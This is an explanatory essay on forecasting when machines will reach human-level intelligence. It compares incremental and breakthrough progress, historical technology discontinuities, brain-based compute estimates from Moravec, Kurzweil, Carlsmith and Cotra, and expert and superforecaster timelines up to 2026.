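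If the premise means only that a machine must achieve what brains achieve, such as remembering and adapting, it is true by the definition of human-level intelligence and gives no reason to wait for neuroscience. The pessimist's argument needs one of the stronger versions, because otherwise people might build a machine that matches the brain even if nobody understands the brain this century.

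## Incremental progress or a sudden breakthrough

People who agree on how much of the brain must be understood to build a machine with human-level intelligence can still disagree on how such a machine would arrive. It might come through incremental progress, with many small improvements, none of them decisive, or through a sudden breakthrough, in which one discovery, or very few, supplies most of what was missing. This contrast supposedly comes from someone named Barnard, but the original text has not been found.

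Tim Tyler, in *The number of insights before superintelligence*, explains why it matters whether progress will be sudden or incremental. If a single theoretical discovery is missing, it could come at almost any time, and the world would probably change quickly afterwards. If what remains is a long engineering project, people can use the progress so far to estimate how long it will take, and a large organisation will probably finish it. Tyler advises researchers working in their basements to look for a job at such an organisation. The leading models now come from companies that spend billions of dollars on them, which supports his advice.

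### A magic bullet or a long slog

Tyler thinks the best case for a breakthrough starts from the brain, much of which consists of huge numbers of fairly simple cells. If researchers worked out how the types of synapse and neuron behave, and how nerve fibres grow and wither, they could make artificial grey matter that worked like the human cortex. Tyler calls this sort of discovery a "magic bullet". He can't rule one out, but he doubts it will happen, because the builder would still lack much of the brain's organisation, including attention, the transfer of memories from short-term to long-term storage, and the circuits that serve the senses and muscles. Biologists have not finished the same work even for a worm, so it is also odd to call it a single discovery.

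Tyler expects "a long hard slog" rather than a sudden breakthrough, mainly because AI had always progressed slowly. Speech recognition, for example, had taken decades, and slow computers were only part of the reason. He also considers a third possibility, that people already have the main insights. The inventors of the aeroplane needed a few basic principles and then a great deal of engineering. If AI is similar, the principles may be that intelligence is a process of learning and that large numbers of simple parts can carry it out, and both ideas are old. Tyler is wary of the comparison with aeroplanes because the problems people have already solved may be the easier ones.

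The psychologist James McClelland helped revive neural networks in the 1980s. In *Is a Machine Realization of Truly Human-Like Intelligence Achievable?*, McClelland (2009) was optimistic that incremental progress was under way in vision, language, memory and planning, "at least up to a point." He estimated that a brain's synapses perform about $10^{18}$ multiplications a second, a thousand times as many as the fastest computers of the day, so one of those computers would take a week to simulate ten minutes of thought. He expected computers to close this gap before 2030, and they did in 2022. But he thought more computing power would not be enough without better theories of what minds have to compute, better algorithms and architectures, and an understanding of how upbringing and education shape human abilities.

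He added "up to a point" because programs were narrow. In his example, Dave, an expert bridge player, has just promised to win twelve of the thirteen tricks, and the contract looks easy. Another expert, who has finished his own game, looks at everyone's cards and then stays to watch. Dave reasons that an easy hand would have bored the spectator by now, works out the one unlikely thing that could go wrong, and guards against it. People can use any information in this way. A bridge program in 2009 had no information about the spectator, and McClelland saw no practical way to write a rule that would make it look for hints anywhere.

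Nobody has written that rule since, but a current language model can often use such a hint if someone describes the scene to it. Did that ability come from a breakthrough or from many small steps?

### One paper and years of scaling

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the strongest candidate for a breakthrough in recent AI. It comes from one paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, which Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published in 2017.

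But the paper was about translation. Its largest model had 213 million weights and took three and a half days to train on eight graphics processors. It scored 28.4 on a standard test of translating English into German, compared with about 26 for the best earlier systems. That was a clear improvement, but the model could not hold a conversation. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had already used attention for translation in 2014, though their network still read a sentence one word at a time. Vaswani and colleagues removed the word-by-word step, so the processors could work on all the words at once during training, which made much larger networks practical.

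Developers then spent years scaling up language models. OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million weights in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 1,500 times as many. Developers added training on human ratings before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and later added extensive training on problems with checkable answers.

Whether one discovery supplied most of what was missing depends on how finely one divides the work. A historian in 2100 might reasonably call the whole period from 2017 to 2026 one breakthrough, while an engineer who lived through it would remember hundreds of small improvements. Without the transformer, engineers would have had to scale up other designs. Some of these have since come close to it at moderate sizes, so the transformer may have saved a few years rather than made the progress possible. If nobody had scaled it up, the transformer would have produced only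 a slightly better translation program.

Predictability is a better test of whether progress is incremental or sudden. In 2016 nobody could have said when such a paper would appear. By 2020 progress on the same technology had become partly predictable. Researchers at OpenAI had found that a language model's prediction error falls regularly as developers add weights, text and computing, so they could estimate how much lower a larger model's error would be.

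### Discoveries and jumps

A sudden discovery changes what people know, but it need not cause a sudden jump in what machines can do. The discovery of the transformer, for example, produced no great jump in ability when it appeared.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued that progress is usually incremental. In the comments on her *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), a reader suggested that human intelligence evolved from that of other mammals without needing very different algorithms. One major insight might therefore be enough to match it in a machine, if followed by about as much work as went into modern physics. Grace replied that she knew of very few fields where one big insight had quickly produced sharp progress in anything important. She thought the effects of big insights were mostly spread over time. Their views were closer than they sounded, because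 the reader also thought the insight would need an enormous amount of work.

Jumps can also happen without a discovery. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking ocean liner a few years later, but only for a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further over the next sixteen years, but this did not affect the record speed for crossing the ocean until one could cover the distance. That flight raised the record about fourfold.

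Something similar could happen in AI with reliability. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them spoils it. A machine that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish fewer than 1% of jobs, since $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. At 99% per step it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. An employer would see a useless machine turn into a useful one, even though its engineers had only been removing mistakes at a steady rate.

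Some people expect a jump at the human level for a different reason. All human brains have nearly the same design, so they argue that the gap between the least and most intelligent people must be small and that a steadily improving machine should cross it very quickly. Grace responds by comparing people to rocket cars that look alike, though some barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. Mending a tank is much easier than designing a rocket car, so an inventor whose own car has just reached crawling speed shouldn't expect it to reach full speed by the evening. People may likewise differ mostly through faults in a shared design, in which case their differences wouldn't show how hard the design is to improve.

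The history of chess supports her view. A program called Mac Hack played in amateur tournaments in 1967, and it took another thirty years for a computer to beat the world champion in a match. But the leap in scores on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026 suggests that machines can move through the range of human ability much faster.

### What each route does to a forecast

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the routes lead to different forecasts. On the incremental route, suppose machines are 50 points short of human level on some scale and gain 5 points a year. They will arrive in

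$$\frac{50}{5} = 10\ \text{years}.$$

After five years they are 25 points short, so five years remain.

On the breakthrough route, suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody makes the missing discovery. The chance that nobody has made it after $t$ years is $0.95^t$. The median wait is the time at which this falls to one half:

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.95} \approx 13.5\ \text{years}.$$

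Past failures do not bring the discovery any closer, so if it has not happened after five years, or even fifty, the median wait from then is still 13.5 years. The wait could also vary widely, with a 10% chance of success within about two years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 45.

Nobody knows the yearly chance, though, and a long run of failures is a reason to think it is low. Suppose that at the start every value of the chance $p$ between 0 and 1 seems equally likely (a uniform prior). After 70 years without success, about the time since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the probability of another ten years without it is

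$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{80}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{70}\,dp} = \frac{1/81}{1/71} = \frac{71}{81} \approx 0.88.$$

That leaves about 12% for success in the next ten years. After only ten years of failure, the same method would have given 48%.

The 12% is only an illustration. The uniform prior implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is absurd. The method also treats every year alike, although far more people work on AI now than in 1960. If the chance of success depends on the amount of research, and the next ten years contain as much research as the last seventy, the same rule gives about 50%.

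The economist David Friedman combined the two kinds of forecast in Cato Unbound's *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including about AI* (2018). He argued that a human-level machine needs a computer about as powerful as a brain, which steady improvement should supply within a few decades, and a program, which might come next week, next century or never. As evidence, he cited AlphaGo, which became the world's strongest Go player when most experts thought a program that could beat a human champion was at least five to ten years away.

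AlphaGo is a good warning to forecasters but a weaker example of a breakthrough, because its designers mostly combined known methods, including neural networks and a search technique from 2006. Friedman's two problems have also become harder to separate, because much of the improvement in programs since 2018 has come from training them on more powerful computers. To that extent, progress on the program has become more predictable too.

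### Jumps in past technologies

History gives some idea of how common jumps are. Grace and her colleagues examined 38 trends in past technologies for AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). They measured each jump by how many years early it came compared with the previous trend. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year, then reaches 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

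By this measure 20 of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a hundred. In 12 trends, or 32%, there was a jump of at least a hundred years that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Ten events caused these:

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
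| The ship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
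| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Power of explosives for their weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

So large jumps do happen, but 32% is too high an estimate for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a separate list of 50 technologies, 12 of which had a "big" discontinuity. It assumes that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. This figure rests on a guess, but it is probably closer to the true rate.

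The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of the trend if we assume that ships had been growing at a steady or exponential rate. But they had been growing faster and faster, and on a curve that allows for this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Few of the ten events depended on a missing discovery. The *Great Eastern* was huge because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted a huge ship, and it lost money for years. Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor closely followed a surprise in basic science. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductivity at temperatures more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 experimenters found a material that superconducted at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, and theorists still disagree about how it works. That discovery was made without a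 theory to explain it, which counts against the view that an intelligent machine must wait for a theory of the brain.

Famous discoveries often produced no jump in progress. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of trend, partly because doctors already had a treatment that worked about as well, though it was much more unpleasant. On average, large and clear jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, and the rest came from smaller steps or jumps that were hard to distinguish from the trend. This suggests expecting incremental progress by default, but with a real chance of a sudden breakthrough.

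Two of the 38 trends were in AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. The network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 was only a few years ahead of trend, and that trend was based on just two years of earlier results. But a broader measure of AI shows that ten years is a demanding threshold in a field that moves this fast.

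### The trend since 2023

The research organisation Epoch AI combines nearly 40 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the scale gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. Combining tests lets the index keep rising after models reach top scores on the older tests.

GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. The best score rose to about 143 by December 2024, with OpenAI's o1, and to 167 by September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. That is a gain of 17 points in the first 21 months and 24 in the next 21. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. A later Epoch AI analysis finds steady gains of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to write out their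 reasoning at length before they answer). Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year.

One idea appears to have nearly doubled the rate of progress, but the April date comes five months before the first reasoning model. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and two separate straight lines fitted them best. Epoch AI acknowledges elsewhere that looking for a single turning point is a simplification, since a real acceleration may be more gradual.

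By AI Impacts' method, o1 was roughly one year ahead of trend. If the best score had risen at 8 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in mid-2024, it would have reached about 134 by December, about nine points below o1's 142.7. A ten-year jump would have needed 80 points, almost twice the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. So the absence of such jumps in AI is weak evidence that progress is smooth in any sense that matters to people living through it.

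The index therefore fits incremental progress better than a sudden breakthrough, but it also shows that incremental progress can be hard to forecast. Someone who extended the old rate from mid-2024 would have expected a score of 167 in early 2029, more than two years after it was reached.

The index is also hard to use as the scale in the invented example because nobody knows which score corresponds to human-level intelligence, or therefore how many points remain. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Progress that forms a straight line on one scale may form a curve on another. An average of many tests can also hide a sudden improvement on one of them.

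The rate of progress may be changing again. The website Globaia reports that METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimated in November 2026 that the rate of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR cautioned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, many small improvements could arrive so close together that the difference between incremental progress and a sudden breakthrough would hardly matter to anyone outside the laboratories.

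### Either route with either position

Both pessimists and optimists about emulating the brain can expect either incremental progress or a sudden breakthrough. McClelland is an optimist who expected incremental progress. He drew on what neuroscientists had learned about how brains represent sights and sounds, and thought that theory, algorithms and architecture would all keep improving.

Grace's reader was optimistic and envisioned a sudden breakthrough. He cited the hypothesis that the brain relies on one learning algorithm, much as Mountcastle proposed for the cortex. If that is right, anyone who found the algorithm would have most of what was missing for human-level machine intelligence.

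Winfield comes closest to combining pessimism with a belief in incremental progress. He doubted the 2029 forecast partly because no very large project was tackling all the hard problems in a coordinated way. He noted that a proposal for such a project, Robot Companions, had reached the shortlist for the European flagship funding that later went to Markram's Human Brain Project, but did not win. This objection concerns the pace of work on many problems, which fits an incremental view, though Winfield also expected to need whole new theories.

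Kassan's pessimism fits a sudden breakthrough better than incremental progress. In 2006 he found that a unifying theory of the brain was missing, and somebody might discover one. Landgrebe and Smith also think a great discovery is missing, but they think nobody will ever make it.

Pessimists who think that one discovery is missing need a reason to believe that its yearly chance is very small before they can be confident that it won't happen soon. A yearly chance of 5% would mean a 40% chance of the discovery within ten years, and even 1% a year would mean nearly 10%. The fact that nobody understands the brain today isn't enough on its own to show that the yearly chance is very small. Pessimists who expect a long series of small steps have a stronger case, because they can point to how many steps remain. But they have to count the steps towards an intelligent machine, which may be far fewer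 than the steps towards understanding the brain.

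## What forecasts based on the brain are worth

To predict when machines will be as intelligent as humans, forecasters need something to measure, and many have used the brain. Some estimate how much computing a brain does and work out when machines will do as much. Others treat copying a brain as an engineering project and assess how far it has progressed. Still others think the brain is so poorly understood that such machines must be a long way off.

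### From an eye to a date

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, assumed that the retina looks for edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take

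$$10^{6} \times 10 \times 100 = 10^{9}\ \text{instructions per second}.$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives $10^{14}$ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that share, so the check gives very little support to his estimate.

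To get from the brain's computing to a date, suppose that an AI program in 1998 could use $5 \times 10^{8}$ instructions per second, which is Moravec's figure. It would need 200,000 times as many, or

$$\log_2 200{,}000 \approx 17.6\ \text{doublings}.$$

If computing power doubles every 18 months, that takes 26 years and gives a date of 2024. The next table shows how the date changes if the estimate for the brain is a thousand times too high or too low, and if computers improve faster or slower.

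| Instructions per second needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{11}$ | 2006 | 2009 | 2013 |
| $10^{14}$ | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| $10^{17}$ | 2026 | 2039 | 2053 |

A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power is almost exactly ten doublings, so it moves the date by 10, 15 or 20 years if computing power doubles every 1, 1.5 or 2 years. The method's main attraction is that even such a poor estimate gives a date within a generation or so of the right one, though only for the hardware.

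Moravec expected home computers to reach $10^{14}$ instructions per second before 2030, and they more or less have. A graphics card that Nvidia began selling to gamers in 2025 for about $2,000 does roughly that many arithmetic operations per second, though these are less flexible than general instructions. He also expected the biggest supercomputers to be powerful enough to imitate a person by about 2008, and by his measure they were. He doubted that anyone would use such an expensive machine for that, and nobody had a suitable program to run on it either.

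When people pointed to AI's slow progress, Moravec replied that researchers had had too little computing power. He argued that a typical AI program ran at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, so thirty years of disappointment was weak evidence of what faster machines would do. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about the paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this meant the field would progress faster if it fired most researchers and gave the rest supercomputers. It's a good question, because people also have to work out what programs to run.

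Moravec's predicted dates for human-level AI were less steady. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in 1988 he predicted 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040.

Ray Kurzweil instead based his estimate on the connections between neurons. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, to get $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020, and brain scans to help supply the software. He still predicted human-level machines for 2029 in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), a collection of answers from technologists.

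The hardware came later than Kurzweil expected. Carlsmith (2020) reports in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that in 2020 a chip that did up to $10^{14}$ operations per second cost about $10,000. At that price, $1,000 bought one two-thousandth of what Kurzweil had predicted. Gaming graphics cards were better value, but still hundreds of times short. The scans haven't supplied the software either. If machines do reach human level by 2029, Kurzweil's date will be right even though two of his main supporting claims were wrong.

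### How much computing is enough

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts about how much computing would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. This is a different question from how much computing the brain does, or the minimum these tasks require. He compares it to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only known bridge is made of bricks. Counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, but a better designer might need far fewer.

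The method he trusts most is to count signals. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and a neuron fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals crossing synapses each second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total lies between

$$10^{13} \times 1 = 10^{13} \quad\text{and}\quad 10^{15} \times 100 = 10^{17}\ \text{operations per second}.$$

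Carlsmith thinks that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals probably fit within the same range, though he is unsure about learning.

Carlsmith also re-examined Moravec's estimate based on the retina. The retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating movement, adjusting to changes in the light, and signaling when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict its output fairly well seem to need at least 10,000 times as much computing as Moravec allowed. Scaling up from these networks gives $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ for the whole brain, but Carlsmith puts little weight on this estimate because the networks may use more computing than necessary.

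Physics suggests a ceiling. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, and the brain runs on 20 watts, so it can erase at most

$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}\ \text{bits per second}.$$

Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so even an ideal conventional computer could do no more operations than this on the same power. The limit isn't strict, because ordinary arithmetic may be an inefficient way to reproduce what a brain does.

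Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ operations per second are probably enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a machine needs more than $10^{21}$. The second figure is a million times the first, and computing power would take about 30 years to grow that much if it doubled every 18 months. But the fastest supercomputer of 2020 was already about 400 times faster than his best guess of $10^{15}$, and nobody had a human-level program for it. Carlsmith warned that his estimate did not mean such machines were near, because somebody would still have to create the software.

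### The cost of training

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to account for the software by estimating how much computing it would take to train a suitable neural network. Her 2020 report, which Epoch AI explains step by step, forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs somewhat from human-level intelligence, but the forecast depends on the brain in much the same way.

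Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and decided how much weight each deserved.

| Anchor | Where the amount comes from | Median operations to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain growing up, from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network about as powerful as a brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
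| Medium horizon | Like the short horizon, with feedback within about 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback within about 30 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | Every nervous system since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low. "Feedback" here means how much experience a network needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Someone can judge a guess at the next word immediately, but may not know for years whether a business plan was good. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

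The simplest version of the lifetime anchor has already failed. At Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ operations per second, a brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Google used about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ to train PaLM, a language model announced in 2022 that was far less capable than an adult. Cotra had allowed for this by raising the figure, partly because what engineers build is usually less efficient than what evolved.

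She then estimated when a developer could afford each amount, given falling prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. Her median date was about 2050.

### What went wrong with 2050

That date now looks late to many people who follow AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that the error came mostly from Cotra's forecast for algorithms and had little to do with the brain. She expected effective computing, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. She was nearly right about spending and prices. However, she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model.

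A crude version of her calculation shows how much this matters. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with roughly $10^{23}$ operations, and the medium-horizon anchor calls for $3 \times 10^{11}$ times as many. At the two growth rates, that takes

$$\frac{\ln(3 \times 10^{11})}{\ln 3.6} \approx 21\ \text{years} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\ln(3 \times 10^{11})}{\ln 10.7} \approx 11\ \text{years},$$

which gives 2041 or 2031. (Cotra's own date was later because she expected growth to slow down.) A thousandfold change in the anchor would move the first date by about five years and the second by about three. The faster computing grows, the less the estimate of the brain matters, so most of the effort that people put into arguing about neurons and nematodes had very little effect on the answer.

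The forecaster John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of Cotra's model, which also lets AI speed up AI research, and got a forecast of 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current expectations. But those expectations could be wrong too, and nobody can say that the corrected model works until a machine as intelligent as humans exists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of the report, distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to make them irrelevant. No new approach has done so yet, although he was right to expect an earlier date than 2050. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model can depend on one or two guesses. This was the better criticism, though he mainly objected to the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper.

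The best defence of the biological anchors is that they give a rough latest date, as Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues. (Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it, helped to run Open Philanthropy at the time.) If developers will be able to afford even a wasteful way of training a mind within a few decades, people shouldn't be confident that it will take centuries. This is a sensible way to use the brain in forecasting, but it assumes that training a large enough network would work at all, which someone who agrees with LeCun about language models may doubt.

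### Forecasts that people can check early

Markram's promise of a human brain within ten years was a bad forecast, but everyone could see it failing long before the deadline. Most AI forecasts can't be checked until their date arrives. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for machines with human-like abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave even odds. He also separated people with relevant expertise from journalists, writers and amateurs.

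The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Of their 62 predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The predictions give little support to the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 that could be used to test it fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

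The experts' dates disagreed so much that most of them must have been badly wrong. They may still have known more than amateurs, because two groups can spread their guesses in the same way and differ in accuracy, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge. The resemblance to failed predictions is also weak evidence, because there were only 15 failed predictions, and only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed by then.

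Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to forecast AI badly, because people learn to forecast from feedback and can't get any on machines that don't exist. Like Tyler, they think that "grind", meaning progress that takes hard work and money, is much easier to forecast than insight. For example, video games often come out late but seldom extremely late, while mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Forecasters who take Moravec's approach treat AI as pure grind, and Armstrong and Sotala object that these forecasters often fail to show that no insight is missing.

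Armstrong and Sotala thought whole brain emulation was one of the few cases where forecasters had shown convincingly that progress depends on work rather than new insight. The 2008 roadmap lists what technicians have to scan, trace and compute, so anyone can check how far each part has come. For example, mapping the brain is now well ahead of recording its activity. But Armstrong and Sotala were probably too generous, because researchers still don't know which details a model can leave out, and finding out may take insight as well as work.

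Human-level machines may arrive by a route other than emulation, so an emulation forecast that is easy to check may still be a poor guide to when they will arrive. In the 2017 collection from IEEE Spectrum, Hanson said that computers would be as capable as the brain "within a century or so" if people managed to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they didn't. The longer estimate matches one he had made by asking AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human ability in twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way, and at that rate reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total.

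Nobody can test those dates yet, but Hanson's ordering already looks doubtful. Emulations have reproduced parts of a fly's behaviour, while language models, which don't copy any brain, have improved far faster than a rate of 5 or 10% in twenty years would suggest.

### Mystery as a reason for a late date

Rodney Brooks also told IEEE Spectrum that machines would need well over 100 years, and maybe many hundreds, to become "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", which was his own rewording of the question. He gave them 50 to 100 years to match a dog. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 appeared in the same feature, but the two men were forecasting different things. Even if a machine matched people at every intellectual task in 2029, Brooks could still say that it wasn't conscious.

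Brooks gave no calculation for his hundred years. People who give a reason for such late dates often say that something basic is missing. Armstrong and Sotala cite the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of how knowledge works. Winfield and Kassan made similar arguments about intelligence and the brain. Any of them might be right that a theory is missing, but as the waiting-time example showed, we can infer little about the date from that. Someone who doesn't know what is missing should allow for a wide range of dates, including early ones.

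Gary Marcus gave a more useful answer in 2017 because he named specific abilities. He thought it could take 20 to 50 years (until 2037 to 2067) before machines could read, comprehend and reason about new situations as fluently as people. By 2026, machines could read most texts fluently, and the best could learn unfamiliar games about as well as an ordinary person. For reading, even 2037 already looks too late. Marcus would probably say that reasoning is still unreliable, and the error rates on office tasks partly support him.

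### Dates given in 2026

The main forecasts of 2026 contain little about the brain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert on its panel expected artificial general intelligence by 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting other events, gave 2047. Both dates assume that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The institute first asked how probable that was. To count, a system has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a higher standard than doing about as well as people do.

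The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Combining that with an even chance of agreement by 2050 if it happens at all gives

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4,$$

or about a 40% chance by 2050. A forecaster who gave both answers would therefore have a median later than 2050 once the condition is removed. The question is about jobs and what other panellists will say, though individual experts may have had the brain in mind when they answered.

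AI Impacts' 2026 survey gave a median forecast of 2042. Such figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for when machines could take over every occupation. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the question through.

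The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, thinks the brain-based method has a surprisingly good record compared with other views at the time, but no longer uses it. The group starts instead from METR's measurements of the longest programming tasks AI systems can finish, with length defined as the time a person would need. This method still compares AI with people, but by their working time instead of their synapses. With its December 2025 model, the project forecast that AI would become able to do all of an AI company's coding in 2032, and in 2026 it moved its dates slightly earlier.

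Test results are better evidence than the brain about existing machines, because forecasters can check their predictions against each new model. The trend may still break, and programming is only part of what people do. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 10% chance that the date would be before the middle of 2027 and another 10% that it would be after 2085.
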